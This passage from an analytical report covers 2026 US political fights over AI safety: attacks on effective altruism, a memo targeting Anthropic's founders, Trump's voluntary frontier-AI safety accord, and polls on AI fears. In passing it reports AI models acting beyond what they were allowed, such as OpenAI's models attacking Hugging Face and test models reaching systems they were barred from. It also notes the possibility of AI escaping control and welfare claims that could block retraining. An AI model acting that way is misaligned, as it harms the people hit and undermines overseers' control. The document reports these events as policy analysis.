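The wider administration also communicated this way. Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026) reported in January on the administration's use of altered images. David Rand of Cornell University said that calling an altered image a meme looked like an attempt to pass it off as a joke. The picture of Trump at the Pentagon was so obviously a montage that it probably fooled no one. But a joke is awkward to answer, because anyone who responds by explaining what effective altruism means looks humorless.

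Some people in Silicon Valley had been mocking effective altruism's name for years before officials campaigned against it, calling themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. They want AI to advance as fast as possible. Mathur names Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work at Google, and the investor Marc Andreessen as leaders of this camp, and describes Andreessen as an adviser to Trump. David Sacks had been attacking effective altruism since 2025, when Roytburg reported Sacks's story of a $1 billion plot, and he was still making the argument in September 2026.

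Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI "before it hardens into legislation". This seems right, since officials kept bringing up effective altruism and said little about the evaluators that Amodei had proposed. This doesn't mean one person directed the attacks. The posts and the Fox News interview came from Michael's office, Sacks had his own podcast, and an adviser outside the government wrote the memo. They may have copied a line of attack that seemed to be working.

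### The memo

Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported on September 24 that the memo had begun circulating that week. A political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House wrote it for Trump to read. Axios obtained a copy, and Curi and Caputo quote its main phrases and summarize other parts, but they don't name the adviser or say what evidence the memo offers.

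The adviser tried to present effective altruism as a fringe, cultish group out of touch with mainstream America. The quoted passages make three claims that can be checked:

- Effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline".
- It puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and, on its current agenda, "possible machine minds over Americans".
- Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, are among the people who "built the [EA] network". The adviser called their ties to it "The Anthropic knot".

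The memo also brings up abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried. Curi and Caputo note that the adviser did not directly connect Amodei to these subjects. Most of them are also a poor guide to effective altruism. The movement has no common position on abortion, and three quarters of the people who answered its 2024 survey were not vegan. Forlini reports that the movement's opponents on social media also pointed to members who favor open borders or think gender is a social construct. Such members exist, but anyone can join by giving to charity, so the movement includes people with many different opinions.

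Sources told Axios that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on AI safety. Months earlier, some of Anthropic's staff had asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president. White House officials advised against it because, as one of them put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. A source close to the administration said Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation" that conflicted with America First.

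Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had also called for slower development. But Altman's co-founder was the largest donor to Trump's super PAC, and Musk had worked for Trump, so either would have been awkward to attack. Amodei had already fallen out with the administration. His company was also about to go public, so an attack on him could cost it money.

### "Built the AI-doom pipeline"

The movement certainly built a kind of pipeline. A student could read 80,000 Hours, decide that AI is the most important problem in the world, attend a training camp paid for by Open Philanthropy, and then take a Horizon fellowship and advise a senator on AI. A journalist on a Tarbell fellowship might write about the senator's bill and quote someone from the Center for AI Safety. The same few donors would have supported every step. The Washington Examiner found that even the populist group Humans First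 began as a project of that center.

But people worried about AI before the pipeline existed. Around 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we build a machine we can't easily interrupt, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. AI companies now call this problem alignment.

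I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker, added another step in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Amodei's fear of recursive self-improvement rests on essentially the same argument, which Good made before Peter Singer wrote about the drowning child and 42 years before GiveWell was founded.

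The idea is old, but its present influence may still come from newer funding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much to revive the idea, also predates effective altruism, having started under another name in 2000. One of its largest early donors, before effective altruists were funding such work, was the investor Peter Thiel, who later backed both Trump and JD Vance.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists who worry about AI, came to that concern in different ways, and neither needed effective altruism to reach it. Hinton, whose research on neural networks made today's models possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He said he had changed his mind after comparing the models with brains. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share all of it, while people have to teach one another slowly,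 through language. Bengio, another pioneer of the field, changed his mind the same year, after ChatGPT came out.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, is a more mixed case. He reached his view as a computer scientist, but in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start his research center. Without the grant, Russell would still have been worried, but fewer colleagues and students would have worked on the problem with him. Much of AI safety is probably like this. Donors could change which subjects a young researcher could make a living studying without persuading anyone of a falsehood.

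It is harder to tell how far the worry has spread among ordinary AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group that gets money from the movement's donors, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Skeptics may distrust the sponsor or the wording, and people who care about the question may have been more likely to answer. Still, the respondents qualified by publishing AI research, and most researchers publish without help from effective altruists.

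The pipeline may also have had an effect that its donors did not want. The writer Casey Mock, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026), argued that what the AI safety community had been telling people for years made something like the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic inevitable. He compared it to driving a six-year-old past a McDonald's after the child has seen a Happy Meal commercial at every break. People who keep hearing that AI could overpower the world's armies may well want it for their own army. If Mock is right, the warnings of doom also made AI more attractive to the Department of War.

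The evidence partly supports the claim. Effective altruists funded much of the work that brings concern about AI into laboratories, newsrooms and Congress. But computer scientists had that concern first, and some of the most prominent came to it independently.

### Foreigners over citizens

Effective altruists generally hold that a foreigner's life counts as much as a citizen's, but no more. Why, then, does so much of their money go abroad?

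The reason is mostly price. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At GiveWell's average of about $4,100 per life saved, that money would save roughly 3,200 people, most of them young children in Africa. Even a donor who valued an American's life a hundred times as highly as a Nigerian's would do far more good, by her own standards, if she gave to Nigeria.

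This comparison is too generous to GiveWell, because $13 million is the most the department would pay to save an American life, and some ways of doing so cost much less. But they would have to be extraordinarily cheap to close the gap, and a rich country has usually paid for the cheapest ones already.

That won't satisfy America First supporters, who may think equal treatment of foreigners is itself the mistake. William Thibeau made this objection well in Compact. An honest version of the memo would have read "foreigners as much as citizens", and many of Trump's supporters would have disliked that idea nearly as much.

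### Shrimp over families

Curi and Caputo mention the movement's musings on shrimp consciousness and link to a post on its online forum titled "Yes, shrimp matter". The argument that shrimp matter begins with Singer, who wrote in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that suffering matters regardless of species. He didn't argue that animals and people should have the same rights, or that their lives have the same value. A pig has an interest in avoiding pain but none in voting.

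Whether shrimp feel pain is uncertain. In 2021 a team at the London School of Economics reviewed the evidence on crabs, lobsters and their relatives for Britain's Conservative government, and found it weaker for the most commonly farmed shrimp than for crabs. The government still included all of these animals, including shrimp, in a 2022 law on animal sentience.

Farms kill hundreds of billions of shrimp a year, many of them by suffocation or on ice. One charity supplies farms with machines that stun the shrimp first. Suppose, hypothetically, that one machine spares 100 million shrimp a year ten minutes of suffering each. That comes to a billion minutes. What it is worth depends on how much a minute of a shrimp's suffering counts compared with a minute of a person's:

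| Weight of a shrimp's suffering (a person's = 1) | Equivalent human suffering that the machine prevents each year |
|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | about 57 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1.9 years |
| 1 in 1 million | about 17 hours |
| 0 | none |

The highest weight in the table is close to a central estimate by Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement. The group also thought the true figure could be far lower. Even at the highest weight, one shrimp counts for very little compared with one child, so the shrimp matter in this calculation only because there are so many of them.

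A conservative could object that if shrimp have any moral weight above zero, some number of them will outweigh any family, just as enough future people will outweigh everyone alive. Many effective altruists are also uncomfortable with this kind of multiplication, and they can refuse to follow it to its conclusion. Someone can buy a machine to stun shrimp, or donate to a dog shelter, without putting the animals ahead of her family.

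### Machine minds over Americans

The argument about "digital minds" is that if a computer program could have experiences that go well or badly for it, its interests would matter morally, for the same reason an animal's do. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by a group of philosophers and AI researchers, some with links to the movement, argued that there was a realistic possibility that such systems would exist in the near future. It did not claim that any existing system was conscious. It asked companies to acknowledge the question, look for evidence and prepare policies.

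According to Curi and Caputo, the memo does not directly tie digital minds to Amodei, although his company has done more about them than its rivals. Anthropic hired a researcher to study the welfare of AI systems in 2024, and in 2025 it gave some versions of Claude the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had such measures in mind when he complained in September that Anthropic treated Claude too much like a person.

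Letting a chatbot end a conversation falls far short of granting it civil rights, and it has almost no effect on Americans. Legal protections that barred a company from switching off or retraining a model without the model's consent would make it much harder to control, and control is what people in AI safety most want. Concern for AI welfare can therefore conflict with concern for safety, and a movement that cared about machine minds above all would not be spending its money on ways to control them.

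### Where the money goes

The adviser's list is about priorities, and a movement's budget shows its priorities fairly well. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors connected with effective altruism gave about $416 million in 2019, most of it from Open Philanthropy. The table compares his breakdown with the gifts that Giving What We Can's pledgers made in 2025.

| Cause | All donors, 2019 (Todd's estimate) | Giving What We Can pledgers, 2025 |
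|---|---|---|
| Global health and well-being | $185 million (44%) | 48% |
| Animal welfare | $55 million (13%) | 12% |
| AI risk | $40 million (10%) | 14%, together with other catastrophic risks |
| Preventing pandemics and biological attacks | $41 million (10%) | counted with AI risk |
| Everything else | $95 million (23%) | 26% |

Poor people alive today come first in both columns. Most of the animal money has gone to farm animals such as chickens, and a small part goes to shrimp. Digital minds don't have a separate line. A pandemic or an AI disaster would kill people alive today, including Americans, though the money for AI and pandemics could also be called money for future people.

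Most of the pledgers behind these figures have ordinary incomes, and their choices may differ from those of a billionaire's foundation. AI's share of the large donors' money has very likely grown since 2019, but funding for health has grown too. Coefficient Giving planned $1 billion for GiveWell's programs in 2026 alone, twice what Nirit Weiss-Blatt counted for work on existential risk from AI over about a decade.

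A budget also can't prove what people believe. Some longtermists argue that almost nothing matters as much as future generations, and the adviser could have quoted them accurately. But they are one part of a movement whose largest cause is still fighting malaria and other diseases in poor countries.

The adviser's second claim is partly supported, but only just. Many effective altruists do reject the idea that citizens or living people should come first. But neither what they usually argue nor what they fund supports the parts about shrimp and machine minds.

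### "The Anthropic knot"

Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, as Scribner noted. They are easy to document:

- **Money.** Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. The next year Bankman-Fried's FTX put in about $500 million. The company that took over FTX's affairs after its bankruptcy has since sold the shares.
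- **Oversight.** Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose part of its board of directors. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano; Neil Buddy Shah, who had been a managing director of GiveWell; and Zach Robinson, who was running one of the movement's umbrella organizations.
- **Family.** Daniela Amodei married Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy. He joined Anthropic in early 2025.
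- **Personal history.** Dario Amodei was among the first 50 or so people to take the Giving What We Can pledge, and he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. He later advised Open Philanthropy on AI while he shared a house with Karnofsky.

Tallinn still had his stake in September and could make a fortune when Anthropic goes public. Mathur quotes his defense that he invests "because I'm terrified AI will kill us all". He may well mean it, but his position is uncomfortable because his investment helped build one of the systems he fears.

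Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the effective altruism movement. His sister Daniela told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the document that describes how Claude should behave, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". She has also taken the 10% pledge.

These statements can be true, but they leave out a lot. Effective altruism has no membership list, a person can give 10% of her income without joining anything, and people change their minds over fifteen years. But Daniela Amodei's remark leaves out that her husband had co-founded one of the movement's first organizations. Mock fairly described Anthropic as still speaking the language of the AI safety world "even while disavowing its label".

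Anthropic also had good business reasons to avoid the label, first after Bankman-Fried's fraud and then after Trump's officials made it an insult. But a company that asks the public to trust its account of dangerous technology would do better to be open about where its founders came from. By playing down the connection, Anthropic made the adviser's "knot" seem like a secret, although most of the facts had been public for years.

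None of that makes the Amodeis founders of effective altruism. GiveWell and Giving What We Can both began while Dario Amodei was a graduate student in physics, and he founded neither. He took a pledge that other people had written. His own contribution came in 2016, when he was the lead author, with Christiano and four others, of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper helped make AI safety respectable among engineers. Its examples are far from apocalyptic, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

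The evidence partly supports the third claim in Dario Amodei's case. He was an early supporter of effective altruism, advised its largest funder and helped create the research field that the funder later paid for. He was one of many people who built the movement's AI wing. According to Axios, the memo placed him "at the foundation" of the whole movement, which overstates his role.

The claim is unsupported for his sister, Daniela Amodei. She worked at the payments company Stripe until 2018 and then at OpenAI, and there is no sign that she founded or ran any of the movement's organizations. Curi and Caputo describe her husband, Holden Karnofsky, as having led "a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety". That is also wrong, because Open Philanthropy gave far more to other causes. Karnofsky did build a large part of the network, and the case against Daniela Amodei rests mostly on her marriage to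 him.

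## What the administration did next, September 29 to early December 2026

On September 29, five days after Axios reported on the White House memo, Dario Amodei signed an AI safety agreement with President Trump at the White House. Trump's staff had earlier advised against a meeting between the two men. Five other companies also signed the agreement. In mid-September, Trump had been calling the danger a hoax. The companies now promised to guard against part of it, but Trump still opposed any law that would make them keep that promise.

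### The accord

Trump posted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of terms and one of signatures, on Truth Social. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

The signers agreed that companies with frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, should have four layers of control:

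1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training and after release. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
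4. An independent committee of the board of directors that gets reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to work out safety standards. They wrote that it might eventually make sense to put these measures into law, but that they would carry them out either way.

Banks control risk similarly. One group takes precautions, another checks them, and directors oversee both. But a bank also answers to government supervisors who can punish it, whereas under the accord nobody outside the company has power over the board.

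On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. Such a system could fail in the same way. People at OpenAI had already noticed the problem, so having more people look for problems would have helped only if executives had listened to them. The board committee might have made a difference if the warnings had reached independent directors who were willing to delay a product.

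### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report that House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as "a statement of principles" with voluntary commitments. The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump expected the companies to police one another because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake".

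He has a point, since a disaster could ruin a company and its rivals would be glad to publicize its failures. But rivals can't see inside one another's laboratories, and skipping a safety check usually doesn't cause a disaster. Suppose a thorough check would delay a new model by a month and cost the company $1 billion. If there is a one in ten chance that anyone finds out about a skipped check, the company saves money on average by skipping it unless being found out would cost more than $10 billion. An auditor who raised the chance to one in two would lower that figure to $2 billion.

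A good auditor could matter a great deal even without a law, but only if someone who can penalize the signer learns of the findings. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and the signers did not promise to share the findings with the government or the public.

Five of the six companies in Trump's accord, all except xAI, had made similar voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023. Those commitments included testing models before release, with independent experts doing some of the testing. The internal team and the board committee go further than the 2023 commitments, as do the deadlines that followed in December.

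In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but said it left other questions about governing AI open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) was less hopeful, arguing that the accord would need the backing of binding enforcement or federal oversight.

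The best argument for a voluntary agreement is that companies can change it quickly. Legislators who wrote detailed technical rules in 2024 would have based them on much weaker models. But Congress could avoid most of that problem by requiring every leading company to have an audit and having an agency keep the tests up to date.

### What became of the September proposals

The accord's outside auditor resembles the evaluators Amodei proposed on September 12. The table compares the main proposals he and OpenAI made that month with what the administration and the companies agreed to.

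| September proposal | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Evaluators with the access of employees, which governments would require | Weakened: each company voluntarily hires an auditor, with no stated level of access |
| Shared safety standards | Taken up: the companies meet to write them |
| Mandatory national rules, including for reporting incidents | Refused for now: the signers only mention possible future laws |
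| Limits on the speed of AI progress | Left out |
| Talks with China on limiting dangerous AI | Refused by Trump |

Amodei's evaluators would have worked inside the company and seen how it trained its models. An auditor, by contrast, could satisfy the accord by visiting occasionally to confirm that the company's own controls worked as described. A diligent auditor might do much more, but the companies did not promise to allow it.

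The accord set no speed limit, which helps explain why all six companies could sign it. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed slowing down, while Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's leaders had supported it. All six companies could accept audits, at least in principle. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let outside evaluators in, so agreeing to audits was a bigger step for the other four.

Trump rejected cooperation with Beijing despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). This rules out Amodei's third step. It also rules out a slowdown of a year or two, because a country with a lead of a few months would lose it by slowing down that much on its own. Without an agreement, only a much smaller slowdown is compatible with Trump's aim of staying ahead.

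Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". He also said that AI had "very real risks" and that ways of dealing with them were "still under discussion", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Zuckerberg also called the accord a start, though he presumably wanted different next steps.

### Why the White House moved

Most reporters connected the accord to the attacks that AI models had carried out over the summer. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that Washington was responding to an unusually worrying series of safety failures by leaving the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached places they were not supposed to, and the accord specifically covers such behavior. CBS News reported in *Trump and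 major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* that calls for tighter guardrails were growing.

Basu also wrote that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and that he presented the accord as proof that a divided industry could still govern itself. Duball described the accord as a stopgap while there is no federal law.

Trump himself argued that the models are too complicated for outsiders to inspect. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. That is a reasonable worry about government inspectors, but it applies equally to the outside auditors in the accord he had just signed. If those auditors can learn to inspect a model, a government could hire people like them.

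He expected AI to do good, and said that when people misused it, "we are going to nab them". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do so. They could pursue a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank, but would have a harder time when nobody told the model to attack anything, as with some of the targets in July.

Vice President JD Vance spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In Paris in 2025, he had told governments to ask whether safety rules would benefit the public or a massive incumbent. The same question applies to the industry accord, because Zuckerberg said that the company leaders had drafted its principles themselves.

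While the accord remains voluntary, it can't do much harm to startups, which haven't signed it. The risk of regulatory capture would arise if Congress turned the companies' own draft into a law for everyone. A startup would then have to pay for an auditor and a board committee designed for firms the size of Google. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, did not raise this concern in the X post that Basu quotes. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and credited Trump's leadership.

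### The "Super Intelligence Force"

On the day of the signing, Trump also issued an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that agencies are to use the term, or "SI", in official communications. Trump asked Congress to write the new name into law.

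"Superintelligence" was an odd choice of word for a president who was trying to calm people down. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose ideas influenced effective altruists, used it as the title of a 2014 book about how machines far cleverer than people might escape human control. Trump's order also applies the word to ordinary software, such as a program that sorts mail, so officials will need another name when they discuss the machines Bostrom was worried about.

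On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The commission enforces antitrust law, so its chairman is well placed to tell the companies how far they can legally coordinate. Amodei had asked the government for this guidance.

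The Wall Street Journal reported that the task force would work to prevent "overregulation" and would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (cited in Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

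A group that sets out to prevent overregulation is unlikely to recommend much regulation. Still, three weeks after he called fears of AI a hoax, Trump asked senior officials to study its risks and put the head of American intelligence in charge.

### Anthropic as partner and opponent

The accord did not end the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The appeals court's ruling four days before the signing let the Department of War keep excluding Claude as a supply chain risk, while the White House accepted Anthropic's promises about the same model's safety. The two positions are compatible because the label concerned what Claude might refuse to do for the military, and the accord mostly concerns what models might do without permission. But the White House's decision to work with Amodei on AI safety is hard to reconcile with the September memo, which portrayed him as the leader of a fringe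 movement that put machine minds ahead of Americans.

The signing did not repair Amodei's reputation among Trump's supporters. The next day, Basu still called him a "MAGA bogeyman". Trump, however, spoke of "a lot of commonality" among the technology leaders and praised their "tremendous self-policing". He needed Amodei's signature on the AI safety accord, which would have looked much weaker without the industry's best-known advocate of a slowdown.

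Anthropic had meanwhile warned investors, in a leaked prospectus for its share sale, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported. Companies list remote dangers in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. But it is a poor way to stir up fear for profit, because its readers were the people Anthropic wanted to buy its shares.

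### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates for two months, until members of the task force met representatives of the six companies on December 3 and set them. The six now included SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, gives the terms.

By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review whether the company is complying with the accord.

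These dates make the accord easier to test. In January anyone will be able to ask Meta or Nvidia who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a public deadline. The word "aim" makes the board meeting less certain than the rest. The penalty for missing any of these dates is embarrassment, since Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still described the accord as "nonbinding".

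The deadlines are in a slightly awkward order, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor may therefore start work without knowing what to measure the company against. The auditors could help to write demanding standards, but a company could also hire an agreeable auditor and then settle on standards it already meets. None of the four deadlines is for completing an audit or publishing its results.

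The task force and the companies also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that are relevant to the security of cryptography. They repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials could reach this reassuring conclusion only by investigating a possible danger from AI.

### Congress

Members of both parties had been working on AI rules for years. In December 2024 a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats published 89 recommendations. At the September signing, Johnson said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the task force's principles and proposed laws, and that consensus was "elusive". In the remarks Duball reports, he did not blame effective altruists for the delay. Duball described Congress as at an impasse.

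Some bipartisan bills would have gone much further than the accord. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program, and bar them from releasing a model if they didn't comply. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

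In the example of the skipped safety check, the minimum fine for a month would be about $30 million, or 3% of what the company gained by skipping the check. The ban on releasing the model would matter far more because it would eliminate the month's advantage.

Hawley is a conservative who has long wanted to restrain large technology companies, so a link to effective altruism would not explain his support for this bill. An opponent could still try to make that link through Blumenthal, who proposed licensing AI companies in 2023, when his office had a fellow whose salary came from Open Philanthropy. But the opponent would face the same problem Sacks had with Steve Bannon and Amy Kremer, which is that some of the people who want the government to test AI are Trump's own supporters.

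Hawley also joined Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, in a 2025 bill that would let people sue AI companies for harm from defective products. After the accord, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that legal liability was needed, along with regulation and an end to the race among developers, because Americans were suffering the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

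Courts have begun to deal with the question without a federal law. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI in California over the attack on Hugging Face. They argue that the company broke a state law against computer crime, and that its models having acted on their own is no excuse. If they win, OpenAI will have to pay for what its models did, whether or not it has kept the promises that Brockman signed at the White House.

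## Do the attacks distract from public concern? The argument and the polls

On September 23, 2026, six days before the AI companies signed Trump's accord, Forlini reported in Fortune that critics saw the attacks on effective altruism as a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Several people have made parts of this argument under their own names. Matthew Adelstein, the student who answered David Sacks in 2025, said that a worry isn't wrong just because some rich people share it. The day after Trump's "hoax" posts, Walker (2026) complained in *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* that Trump had talked about science fiction and ignored the use of AI to wage war and invade people's privacy. In October, Singer (2026) wrote in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that the administration was "out of step with the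 public" on AI.

These critics argue that worry about AI extends far beyond effective altruists, and that attacking the people who warn about it doesn't answer their warnings. Forlini adds that Trump and other opponents of regulation want to discredit that worry before it leads to legislation.

### How many Americans are worried

The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". Singer puts the number of effective altruists worldwide in the tens of thousands, so they make up a tiny part of that 64%.

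Fear of extinction is also common. Politico surveyed more than 2,000 adults in September, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That view was held by 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 60% of people who had voted for Trump (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Another 22% of the whole sample saw a very small risk or none. On this question, most Trump voters are closer to effective altruists than to the adviser who wrote the White House memo and tried to present the movement as out of touch with mainstream America.

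However, the results depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll from late May and early June in which only 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% were concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". Two YouGov polls fall in between. One asked about technology in general (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*), and the other asked about AI (*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*).

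| Poll (all 2026) | Respondents | What they said | Share | Political split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March | Americans | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | Democrats 46%, Republicans 37% |
| Jain, May 29 to June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | not given |
| Politico, September | over 2,000 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | Harris voters 70%, Trump voters 60% |
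| YouGov, September | Americans | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | not given | liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | not given |

Many of Quinnipiac's 73% may be concerned about extinction but think it improbable, just as people buy smoke detectors without thinking a fire is likely. Politico's 63% includes everyone who called the risk moderate, which could mean one chance in twenty to one person and one in three to another. The 17% who told Politico that AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity are a better guide to how many people expect it, and Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to give that answer.

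Some of the difference between 27% in June and 63% in September may be a real change in opinion, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September. But the two polls used different questions, so nobody can say how much.

The parties differ more over how serious the risks are. Economist/YouGov (2026) polled Americans from September 18 to 21, including 1,401 registered voters. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

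These polls support the critics on how widespread the concern is. Sacks never denied that Americans distrusted AI. He said that donors had manufactured the distrust, and the polls don't refute that because they measure how many people are afraid, not what made them afraid.

### Jobs, children and electric bills

In 2025 Adelstein told Fortune that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not about extinction. The September polls show that fear of extinction is now too common for that to be quite right. But other worries remain more widespread, and people seem to care about them more.

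Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. In YouGov's March poll, 79% were concerned about what technology does to children's development and 83% about privacy, roughly twice as many as feared that a technology would end the human race. When a poll in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked voters for their biggest concern, 29% named higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% lost jobs. Data centers use a lot of electricity, and by October they had become a prominent issue in several midterm races.

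Even people who fear that AI will do terrible harm often worry more about humans misusing it. When Quinnipiac asked them which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about models acting on their own to harm people.

Many people hold several of these fears at once. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks that would run day and night, but he also brought up *The Terminator*. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

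Jain's poll gives a rough idea of which fears affect votes. Only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. About 2% both ranked it that high and thought it likely to cause extinction, since 27% of all voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI as a top issue. So only around a third of the voters who cared most about AI expected it to cause extinction, hardly more than the 27% among all voters, and the rest must have had other reasons for ranking it so high.

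This strengthens the distraction argument in one way. Theusch would still worry about his job even if officials persuaded every American that effective altruists were cranks. The donors Sacks complained about paid for work on extinction, so officials can't address people's concerns about wages, children and electric bills by attacking them.

But Amodei and Jacob Coxon had just warned that AI could escape human control, and reporters were asking Trump about it, so he didn't choose the subject of a takeover by himself. He could hardly have answered them by talking about electricity prices. Walker is right that Trump ignored the harm AI is already doing, but almost everyone else ignored it too for most of that week.

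### What a source's motives can tell us

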